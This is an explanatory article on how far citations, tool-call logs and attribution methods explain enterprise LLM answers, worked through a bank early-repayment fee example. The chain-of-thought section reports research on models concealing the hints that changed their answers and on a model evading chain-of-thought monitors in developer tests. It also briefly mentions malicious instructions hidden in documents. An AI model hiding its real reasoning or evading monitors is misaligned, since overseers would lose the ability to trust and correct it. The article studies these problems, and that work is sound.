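# Citations and deterministic tool calls as explanations of enterprise LLM answers: what they show and what they do not

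## What would it mean to explain an LLM's answer in a business?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Businesses use LLMs to answer questions from customers and staff about contracts, fees, accounts and internal rules. The answers read well whether or not they are correct, so firms look for ways to let people check them. The two main methods are to have the answer cite documents and to have ordinary software, which gives the same output for the same input, do the calculations and apply fixed rules. Both are called explanations, but whether they explain an answer depends on what someone wants to know about it.

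Before a firm uses a model, its developer trains it on a large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (parameters) until the model predicts the next word well. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces next-word prediction from early statistical models to today's chatbots and notes that people still do not generally understand how a model arrives at a particular word. Whatever the model can state from training alone is its *parametric memory*. The *context* is all the text that the system gives the model for one answer: instructions, the user's question and anything the system adds. This difference matters to a bank because parametric memory may well hold the terms of a typical mortgage but is unlikely to hold the terms that the bank's own lawyers revised last month.

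*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) fills that gap by searching a document collection and putting the passages it finds into the context before the model writes its answer. A *citation* is a marker that links a statement in the answer to a document or passage. For sums and rules, a firm connects the model to *deterministic tools*, such as a calculator, a database query or a rules engine. These run outside the model and return the same output for the same input and stored data. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. The surrounding system then runs the tool and puts the result into the context.

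### A fee for early repayment

Suppose a customer owes a bank 240,000 on a loan and asks the bank's assistant what it would cost to repay 60,000 early. The bank's policy lets a borrower repay 10% of the balance free of charge each year and sets a fee of 1% on anything above that. The sum has three steps:

- free part: 10% of 240,000 = 24,000
- excess: 60,000 − 24,000 = 36,000
- fee: 1% of 36,000 = 360

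The assistant answers that the fee is 360 and cites the policy paragraph. It has also sent the three steps to a calculator without showing the user.

Anyone who doubts the two percentages can check them in the cited paragraph of the policy. The citation does not support the 360, because that number appears nowhere in the policy. The calculator's log records its inputs and outputs, so an auditor can rerun the three lines and get the same result. The log does not show whether 10% and 1% were the right percentages to use.

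The citation and the tool call leave out some of what produced the answer. The model treated this paragraph as the one that applies to the customer's loan, took "early" to mean this year, assumed that the customer had not already used part of the free allowance, and turned an English sentence into a formula. It may also have produced the 1% from parametric memory, since such charges are common enough in lending, and attached the paragraph afterwards. The customer would see the same answer with the same citation.

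### Evidence, process and computation

Someone who asks the bank to explain the 360 could want different things. The customer most likely wants *evidence*, a reason to believe that the fee is 360. The policy paragraph and the sum provide that, even if the assistant found the number by luck. An auditor may want the *process*, meaning what the software system did, including which version of the model was running, which passages the search returned, what inputs the calculator received, and whether an employee looked at the answer before it went out. Good logs record these details. An engineer who has just watched the assistant give a different customer a wrong fee wants to know why the model wrote those words. That depends on the *computation* inside the model, which neither the policy nor the logs show.

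Technical writers sometimes conflate showing a model's sources with explaining its answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the field into local explainability, which concerns a single output, and mechanistic interpretability, which concerns the model's inner workings. They describe an earlier survey that lists RAG, under the name "data grounding", among the ways to explain a single output. This seems too generous, because retrieval shows only which text the model had available. Finding out whether that text affected the output takes separate tests.

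Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, distinguishes five kinds of explainability. Process explainability covers the steps taken and the parts that people and AI played in them. Design explainability covers the model's purpose and training, and data explainability covers the data used to train and operate it. Model explainability would require identifying the inner mechanisms that caused an output. Rationale explainability requires only the main factors behind a decision. In the guide's example, an applicant who is refused a mortgage learns that her credit score was low and her debts were high relative to her income, which is roughly what US credit law entitles her to know. She does not learn the exact weight of every factor, which a human loan officer could not give her either. The guide concludes that for most decisions generative AI can already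 meet the standard that people expect of human deciders.

The comparison with human deciders is fair but limited. In the mortgage example, the recommendation comes from an ordinary scoring algorithm, not an LLM, and a reviewer can trace such an algorithm step by step. In the example of an AI tool that scores résumés, the guide's argument depends on supposing that the tool could name the two factors that weighed most heavily. Naming those factors is a claim about the computation, so someone has to show that the factors an LLM names are the ones that actually affected its output.

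### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because it was trained to produce ones that do, but they need not reflect what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model's answer was correct.

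Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would have made the judge wary.

A reader who finds an explanation sensible has judged its plausibility, which does not establish its faithfulness. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg support this claim with an invented system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because highlighted content words go with correct answers, but the highlights do not show how the model reached any of its answers. A citation could likewise be a useful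 sign that an answer is right without showing where the answer came from.

They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there will always be cases where it departs from the model's process. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose on a given kind of task.

### Asking the model for its reasons

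The easiest way to explain the 360 would be to ask the assistant how it got that figure. It will probably give a neat account of the free allowance, the excess and the 1%. The lawyers at Debevoise advise against relying on such accounts because, they argue, an LLM has no knowledge of its own workings.

A model's explanation of its answer can leave out part of how it got there. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it solved 36 + 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and other parts did actual calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the model's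 description left out the lookup.

A firm might hope for a better explanation from the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning text that many models write before or with the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it. Barez and colleagues had an LLM classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and in 21.7% the method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Their review of the evidence suggests that it often is not. Sometimes the chain contains an error that the final answer corrects without saying so. In the loan case, the chain might put the excess at 34,000 while the answer still gives the fee as 360. An auditor who followed the written steps would get 340, so those steps cannot fully explain how the model produced the answer.

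Most of the evidence, though, comes from a single experimental design. Because an experimenter cannot look up the true cause of a model's answer, she introduces a known one. She gives the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. She then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

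Turpin and colleagues made the design well known in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, as Barez and colleagues report, they reordered the answer options so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the ordering and gave other reasons for the answer. Those models are long out of date, and the result now matters mainly as the start of a line of research.

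*Reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, do better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a sentence to exam questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. One question was which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answered Mississippian without this hint but switched to Hohokam when the hint was added. In one chain of thought, it reached Mississippian, noted that the professor had chosen otherwise and deferred to him. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam built the mounds. Chua and Evans counted only chains of the first kind as faithful. When the hint had changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time,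 against 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 25%. The worst result came from the test closest to everyday business use, in which Chua and Evans had the user reply to a first answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" A bank's customers will push back like this every day. When models changed their answers after this reply, they almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

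Chua and Evans also guess at why ordinary models do so badly. Developers have often trained them with a second model that scores whole responses, including the reasoning, for how good they seem. When GPT-4o stood in for such a scorer, it favored responses that hid the hint's influence rather than those that disclosed it. If real scorers behave the same way, the training rewards plausible reasoning over faithful reasoning. This evidence is indirect, as Chua and Evans acknowledge.

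Later in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", which tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young ran a similar experiment on twelve models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hint changed the model's choice in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's number of active parameters barely predicted how often it acknowledged hints. The kind of hint mattered more. When a hint that claimed to come from an illicit look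 at the answer key changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 79.4% of the time, compared with only 35.5% for a false reminder that the model had given a certain answer before.

Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while the other two studies got 59% and 39% for nominally the same model. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result to his blunter hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and perhaps a changed version of the model. The standard makes a large difference in his own data, where the average over all twelve models was 69.7% with one LLM as judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword matching and other LLM judges. No single percentage from this literature deserves much weight, but the studies do support the conclusion that influences regularly go unmentioned, and that how often depends on the model and the kind of influence.

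Young also compares the models' reasoning with their final answers, which are usually all that people see in customer service. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it may arise because final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer learns even less about what shaped it than the chain-of-thought figures suggest.

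Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model computes many things in parallel and a readable text has to leave most of them out. They took three small models whose chains failed the hint test at least 80% of the time and applied other tests to the failures. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting for 60%, so those chains affected the answer even though they omitted the hint. They also sampled many chains for the same question. With the professor hint, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of sixteen chains, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely helped with hints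 hidden in formatting or data tags.

This is a good objection to the claim that chains of thought are mere decoration, but it is less useful to a bank, which stores only one chain for each answer. If that chain leaves out the real influence, it doesn't help the reader that one of sixteen alternative chains would have named it. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness, at least for the factors that matter most to the outcome. Their standard seems better for a business that has to account for individual answers.

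They grant that a chain is more likely to be part of the real computation when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing the steps down. The repayment fee is an easier problem. It takes three lines of arithmetic, and a current model could quite possibly produce the 360 without writing any steps, so the chain might not show how the model reached its answer. Applying these results to this or any other bank example is an extrapolation, because the experiments used exam questions and artificial hints, not policy documents and loan balances. Chua and Evans acknowledge that limitation.

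The problem may not fade as models improve. The most detailed developer statement of 2026 is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September. It states that the model's *monitorability*, or how well someone who reads the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour, has decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a chain can reveal a bad plan without describing the whole computation. OpenAI found Astra better able to control what its chain of thought contains and less likely to put incriminating information there. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It still concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"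 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease".

Design choices may make a model's reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes text through the same layers several times before producing each word, so the model can do more of its computation without writing it out. The safety researchers it quoted were less worried about Astra than about competitors who might take the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. A bank that licenses its model from a developer can't control whether those steps stay readable. It can keep the policy paragraph and the calculator's log, which will stay readable even if the chain of thought does not.

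## How does a system attach sources to an answer?

Before the bank's assistant can cite the repayment policy, the software around it has to find the right paragraph in the bank's files. That software splits the documents into passages ahead of time and searches them when a question comes in. A second program often reorders the search results (*reranking*) before the best few go into the model's context. After the model has answered, the software turns each citation marker into a link that the customer can open. Errors made before the model starts writing can be enough to give the customer a false answer with a sound citation.

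### From the files to the link

Some mistakes come from the document collection. Suppose the bank's old policy set the fee at 2%, its lawyers have since cut it to 1%, and nobody has added the new version. The assistant will quote a fee of 720 and cite a paragraph that fully supports it. Adding the new version without removing the old one may not help much, since the two differ by one digit and a search that compares wording is unlikely to favor either. The system needs a date or status on each document and a rule for using it.

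The system also has to check which documents each user may read. If the collection includes a staff memo on when to waive fees, the system must exclude it before filling the context for a customer's question, because the model can repeat anything in that context. If an access rule is too strict, the assistant answers from an incomplete set of documents, and its citations don't show that anything is missing.

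Splitting a document into passages can also separate facts that are needed together. If one passage ends after the free 10% and the next begins with the 1%, neither alone is enough to work out the fee, and the search may return only one of them. Longer passages make this less likely but give the reader more text to check.

Search programs compare either words or *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested both methods on questions about long PDF documents. For 46 questions where a needed fact appeared on more than one page, the first result supplied the needed facts only 39% to 57% of the time, even though any of those pages would do. Searching for a particular figure is also unreliable, since one like 1% probably appears in many paragraphs of a bank's files.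 When they looked for restatements of a fact by finding the same figure elsewhere in the document, only a quarter of the pages they found restated it.

Because the first result is often wrong, systems pass several passages to the model. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the question to find more candidate passages, then reranks them to choose which ones the model sees. The model cannot use or cite a passage that the reranker drops.

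The system then builds the prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) formally describes this step as joining the question and the passages, most relevant first, into a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue. If the instructions ask for citations, the model writes a marker after a statement, such as a passage number in brackets. It predicts the marker the same way it predicts any other text, and no separate step looks up where the statement came from.

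The surrounding software can check that a passage with that number exists and link to it, but the link may still lead to the wrong place. Yuan and colleagues found wrong evidence pages in 12 of 220 questions from a published benchmark. Some references used the printed page number, which differed from the page's position in the PDF, and others were off by one. A bank that builds links from page numbers can easily make the same mistakes.

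### Before, during or after the answer

A system can choose its citations at different points in producing an answer, and the timing limits what a citation can show the reader. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the system must have retrieved the document, the document must support the statement, and the document must have causally affected what the model wrote.

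In the simplest arrangement, the model answers from parametric memory and a search finds supporting sources afterwards. The policy paragraph was not in the context when the model wrote the 360, so the retrieved copy cannot have affected the answer. The model's training data may have included the same text, but the later search doesn't show whether it did.

Other systems retrieve passages, let the model answer from them, and then match the finished answer to sources in a separate step. In the version that Wallat and colleagues describe, this step runs a second, independent search, so it may cite a document that was never in the model's context. They call both this arrangement and the previous one "unfaithful to the model by design". *MegaMem* restricts the matching step to passages that were in the model's context, and the step can't alter the answer. Without it, answer quality stayed the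 same, but the average number of documents reported to the reader rose from 2.31 to 5.00.

"Unfaithful by design" is a little strong for this stricter version. A passage that was in the context and supports the statement could plausibly have caused it, and the matching step may well cite the right passage. But the step only compares texts, so it would have cited the policy paragraph even if the model had recalled the 1% from parametric memory. Its choice is therefore not evidence of how the model arrived at the answer.

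The matching can also link an answer to a passage that doesn't support it. Some systems cite the passage most similar to the answer. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that the popular toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex offer this option. Other systems use an *entailment model*, which judges whether one text follows from another. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about library alarms says that entering a code can prevent false alarms, but the cited document says that the code stops the siren after someone has set it off by accident. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters accepted the citation, presumably because the two texts share so many words.

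Many systems have the model write citation markers inline as it answers. These citations can be faithful because the passages are in the context and the same model writes both the statement and the marker. Wallat and colleagues group such citations with chains of thought, as explanations a model gives of itself, and find no guarantee that they are faithful. A marker at the end of a sentence comes after the words it is supposed to account for, so the model may pick the passage it drew on or one that agrees with what it has already written.

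Models can also fail to follow the citation instructions. Qi and colleagues prompted two small open models from 2023, LLaMA 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, to cite as they answered, and the models left 62% and 55% of their sentences uncited. Models that old and small are a poor guide to current ones, but the software still has to handle uncited sentences and references to passages that don't exist.

Having the model choose its evidence before it writes avoids some of this. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model copies relevant spans from the documents, groups the spans that belong in one sentence, and then writes the answer sentence by sentence, each time using the next group and the sentences so far. The chosen spans become the citations. In the loan case, the model would copy "10% of the balance" and "1% on anything above that" before writing about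 the fee.

Their software searches the documents for an exact match to each copied span and discards any span it can't find. This guarantees that the quoted words exist in the source, but not that they support the sentence or that the document is still in force.

The main gain in the experiments was shorter citations. When Google's Gemini answered questions with inline citations, the cited text averaged about 2,150 tokens per sentence, because each citation pointed to a whole document. Choosing spans first reduced this to 65. With that method, a larger share of sentences also passed an automatic check for support than with inline citations in question answering, but a smaller share did in news summarization.

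Of these arrangements, choosing spans before writing comes closest to making the citation part of how the model produces the answer. But the model still receives the full documents with the spans highlighted, so neighbouring text and parametric memory can also influence what it writes. The selection itself could also be biased, since a model that was already likely to answer that the fee is 1% could choose the span that agrees.

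### Deleting passages to see what changes

None of these arrangements measures whether a passage affected the answer. Measuring that requires an intervention, most obviously removing the passage. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call the task *context attribution* and distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. When a model misreads a passage, that passage causes the resulting statement but no passage supports it, so only a search for causes leads to the misread passage.

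The method keeps the answer fixed. The system deletes a passage, gives the model the remaining context and the same question, and computes how probable the original answer would now be, word for word. It usually expresses the result as a *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a certainty and falls further below 0 as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose the sentence about the fee has a log-probability of −0.2 with all passages in place, −3.1 without passage A (the policy paragraph) and −0.25 without passage B (a general page about loans). The drops are:

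- passage A: −0.2 − (−3.1) = 2.9
- passage B: −0.2 − (−0.25) = 0.05

The probability of the answer falls from 82% to about 4.5% without source A, and to 78% without source B. Removing A makes the answer about 18 times less likely. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by a factor of at least two. By that standard, only A is relevant.

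Deleting every source in turn (*leave-one-out*) takes one run of the model per source. If the sources are single sentences, a long context may require a hundred runs for each statement. ContextCite, the method that gives the paper its name, economizes by deleting many sentences at once. It draws random subsets of the sentences, each subset as likely as any other, and records how probable the original answer is with each. If *v* is a list with a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every sentence deleted, and *f(v)* is the probability of the original answer with what remains, the method fits the formula

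log( *f(v)* / (1 − *f(v)*) ) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The left side converts probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, to values that can be any real number, so that a sum can approximate them. Each weight *w* is the score of one sentence. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the problem because usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

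Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers by two small open models. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out and the other simple methods they tried at finding the sentences whose removal hurt the answer most. They also hid malicious instructions in documents. When an instruction changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A bank whose assistant reads outside documents might want the method just to find such instructions.

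Later work has tried to reduce the computation that removal requires or to make it more accurate. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model as a stand-in for the real one and gives up some accuracy for speed. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose each deletion, and report up to 30% fewer runs with attributions at least as good.

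Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to deleting one sentence at a time. At every position in the answer, they compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the sentence, whereas ContextCite considers only the tokens the model actually wrote. Their method picked the sentence that the benchmark lists as evidence about 10.7% more often on average than the methods they compared it with, and ran up to three times as fast. However, it needs a run for every sentence, so a 32-run ContextCite takes less compute on a long context. The test also measures how well a method finds supporting sentences at least as much as how well it finds the sentences that caused the answer.

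Whether a bank can use these methods depends on its model supplier. Pan and colleagues say their method works with a closed model if its interface returns log-probabilities. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) needed log-probabilities for every token of an answer, with and without the passages. They used only open models in their experiments because closed frontier models don't provide this data.

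### When two passages state the same clause

The calculation above gives misleading scores when two retrieved passages contain the same information. Suppose the search returns both the policy's clause on early repayment (passage A) and a customer leaflet that repeats it (passage C). The answer's log-probability is again −0.2 with every passage included. It falls only to −0.25 if either A or C is deleted, because the model can still read the clause in the other. Each passage therefore scores 0.05, the same as the irrelevant page, and an auditor who deletes one passage at a time would conclude that the model hadn't used the bank's documents. She would see the log-probability fall to −3.1 only if she deleted both.

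Duplicates like this are common in the documents that financial firms work with. Yuan and colleagues found that 14 of 26 questions about financial reports concerned a fact that the report stated again outside the passage marked as evidence. In one report on voters' opinions, a single percentage appeared in two charts and two passages of text. The researchers hid the marked evidence and asked four models the questions again. Of the answers that had been correct, 76% to 94% stayed correct. When the researchers hid every copy, only 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the initially correct answers, hiding only the marked evidence would not have revealed that the model depended on the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose questions whose facts appeared more than once, so the percentages don't describe documents in general.

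A fairer way to divide the credit comes from game theory. The *Shapley value* of a passage is the average amount that it adds over all the orders in which one could add the passages. For two passages, *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026), which is about comparing models, sets out the formula in a form that carries over directly. Half the credit comes from what a passage adds alone, and half from what it adds when the other is already there. Either copy alone raises the log-probability from −3.1 to −0.25, a gain of 2.85, and the second copy adds 0.05:

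- passage A: ½ × 2.85 + ½ × 0.05 = 1.45
- passage C: ½ × 2.85 + ½ × 0.05 = 1.45

The two values add up to the full 2.9, so the clause no longer seems irrelevant. But exact Shapley values require a run for every possible combination of passages, which is 64 runs for six passages and too many for any computer for 98 sentences. Each copy's share also shrinks as the number of copies grows. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because its method is meant to pay document owners and discourage duplicates. It is a problem for an auditor, because a clause that appears in ten leaflets could have ten negligible scores.

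ContextCite divides the credit in much the same way. A linear formula fitted to the four log-probabilities in the example gives each copy a weight of 1.45. It predicts a log-probability of −0.95 when one copy is missing, but the actual value is −0.25. The prediction is wrong because a sum of separate effects can't represent the fact that either copy is enough on its own. Yuan and colleagues found in practice that when a copy was present, the marked passage received about a third of its usual score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Together, the copies received about as much as a single passage normally does.

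The remedy is to delete all the copies at once, which requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for passages that state the same fact with the same value. In whole documents, it found only about half of the pages with copies. It did better on the shorter inputs of the masking test, where hiding the copies it found closed 78% of the gap between hiding one place and hiding every known copy. Even with a complete list, deleting A, C or both can show that the answer depends on the clause, but not which copy the model read. The bank would want to know whether the model read the leaflet if the leaflet is out of date and merely happens to state the current fee.

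*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids all these runs in another way. It breaks an answer into key points, has an LLM score how well each source supports each point, and computes exact Shapley values from those scores. With *n* sources and *m* points, this takes *n* × *m* requests, or as few as *n* or *m* if each request covers several pairs. This may be a sensible way to divide payments. But it never tests how the answer changes when a source is missing, so even though it uses Shapley values, it belongs with the methods that look for support after the answer is finished.

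### Reading the model's internals

Someone who runs the model on their own machines can look for the influence of a passage inside it. Qi and colleagues do this in two steps with a method that they call MIRAGE. The first step finds the words in the answer that depend on the retrieved passages. At each position *i*, the method compares the model's predictions for the next token with and without the passages:

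*m*ᵢ = KL( predictions with passages ‖ predictions without )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A token counts as context-sensitive if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. In the sentence about the fee, "the" would score low, and "1%" would score high if the model would probably have produced something else without the context.

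The second step traces each sensitive token back to the passages. The method first finds the token the model would have written without them. Suppose the model wrote 1% but would otherwise have written 2%. The method then uses the model's gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, to compute how strongly each word in the context pushed the model toward 1% and away from 2%. It keeps the words with the strongest push and cites the documents they come from. In the library example, where the entailment model accepted a bad citation, MIRAGE found no document that had influenced the statement and cited nothing.

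On short factual answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, or 87% after Qi and colleagues tuned its threshold on 142 examples. The 11-billion-parameter entailment model, with the help of machine translation, agreed with them 84% of the time. These figures suggest that MIRAGE's citations are plausible, but they don't establish faithfulness, because the annotators judged whether a document supported the answer and could not see what the model had used. The case for faithfulness rests on how the method works. Qi and colleagues concede that the most faithful approach would be to delete every combination of passages, which is impractical.

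MIRAGE needs two ordinary runs of the model, plus a backward pass (the heavier computation that yields gradients) for each sensitive token. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which reduces the computation per answer much further. AT2 uses *attention heads*, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It learns how much weight to give each head by checking it against the effects of real deletions. Simply averaging over the heads gives good attributions for some models but very poor ones for others. The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, attributing an answer takes less than half the time of one run, and the results are about as good as those of a ContextCite-style method that makes many deletions. Because AT2 learns to predict the effects of deletion, it presumably has the same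 trouble with duplicates.

Both methods need access to the model's inner workings, so a bank that rents a closed model can't apply them. There is also little evidence yet that a bank with full access could tell whether a given figure came from its documents or from parametric memory. Abbas and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on that task, using six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. To establish where each figure came from, they replaced figures in the passages with false ones and checked which figure the model gave. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen claim from memory above one from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51.

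The best methods averaged 0.79. They compared the model's predictions at the disputed figure with and without the passages, much like the first step of MIRAGE, which Abbas and colleagues did not run. That average is an upper bound because the researchers told the method which figure to examine. When it had to consider every number in the answer, its score on one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Nobody designed these methods for this task, and Abbas and colleagues explain why deletion in particular does badly at it. Deleting a passage shows how much the passage adds to the probability of the answer, which is little if the model has already learned the fact elsewhere. For example, if the bank's model would already have given a 1% fee a high probability without the policy paragraph, deleting that paragraph would barely lower the answer's probability, even if the model had taken the figure from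 it.

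## How often do the cited sources support the answer?

Finding out whether a passage influenced the model takes special methods and often access that a bank doesn't have, but anyone who can read the passage and the statement can check whether the passage supports it. Researchers have checked this support on search engines, medical chatbots, news assistants, legal research tools and long PDF documents. The failure rates they report range from 3% to 97%, largely because they count different things.

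### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully back. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to back their statement. Suppose the bank's assistant tells the customer four things:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Do the sources back it? |
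|---|---|---|
| You can repay 10% of the balance free of charge each year. | policy | yes |
| Anything above that costs 1%. | policy, leaflet | yes, each on its own |
| Repaying 60,000 now would cost you 360. | policy | only in part |
| The bank takes the fee from your current account. | none | no |

- recall: 2 of 4 sentences = 50%
- precision: 3 of 4 citations = 75%

The third sentence lowers both figures because the number 360 is not in the policy. A rater who does the arithmetic herself might accept the sentence as supported, but neither measure counts the calculator's log as support.

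Some statements need two sources. If one passage contains the free 10%, another contains the 1%, and a single sentence states both, neither passage backs the whole sentence but together they do. Liu and colleagues count both citations as good. Their formula is

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of citations and *F* the number that fully back their statement. *P* counts citations that back only part of a statement, and only where the citations back the whole statement together and none does so alone.

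A system can raise one measure while lowering the other. If the assistant cited every document in the bank's files after every sentence, its recall would be high and its precision close to zero. If it cited a source for only one sentence in ten, and that source supported the sentence, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. Liu and colleagues also require a source for every statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic", so an uncited sentence lowers recall even if everyone knows it is true.

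### Human raters and automatic judges

Liu and colleagues recruited 34 people online, screened them with a test, and had them read the answers and the cited pages. A statement counted as supported if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, [statement]". Each answer took about four minutes to rate. Three people rated each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

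Checking sources by hand is slow and expensive, so many newer studies use an entailment model or a general LLM to judge whether a source supports a statement. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced an automatic judge called SourceCheckup, which agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

People agree with one another about that often on such tasks. In *Hallucination-Free?*, an audit of legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues (2024) had a fourth expert regrade 48 answers, and her verdicts matched the original ones 85.4% of the time. They still rejected automatic grading for their study, arguing that deciding whether a case supports a legal claim takes legal training.

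An agreement rate of 88% also leaves room for a large error in the final figure. If the sources really back 70% of the statements and all of the judge's mistakes are rejections of good citations, the measured figure will be 58%. If the judge wrongly accepts as many citations as it wrongly rejects, the figure will be 70%. An audit that relies on an automatic judge should therefore also report which way the judge errs. Wrongly accepting a citation is the more dangerous mistake, because it would make a system look better than it is. The entailment model made this mistake when it accepted a citation about library alarms because the wording overlapped.

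### References that do not exist

A model that answers without any documents writes its references from parametric memory. It was trained on a great many web addresses, case names and article titles, and it can produce a new one that looks right but does not exist. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-4 with a search engine invented no links, but nearly half of its answers still contained at least one statement that its references did not support.

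Results from models without retrieval are weak evidence about systems that have it. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested references on ten topics in intensive care for the brain, using a single prompt without retrieval. It describes this setup as a baseline that does not reflect a well-designed deployment.

Systems with web search can still invent links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten such systems. They requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted a dead link as stale if it had an archived copy and as invented if it did not. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of links counted as invented.

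Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds. That seems doubtful, because the archive has no copy of many real pages, and those that have since gone offline would count as invented.

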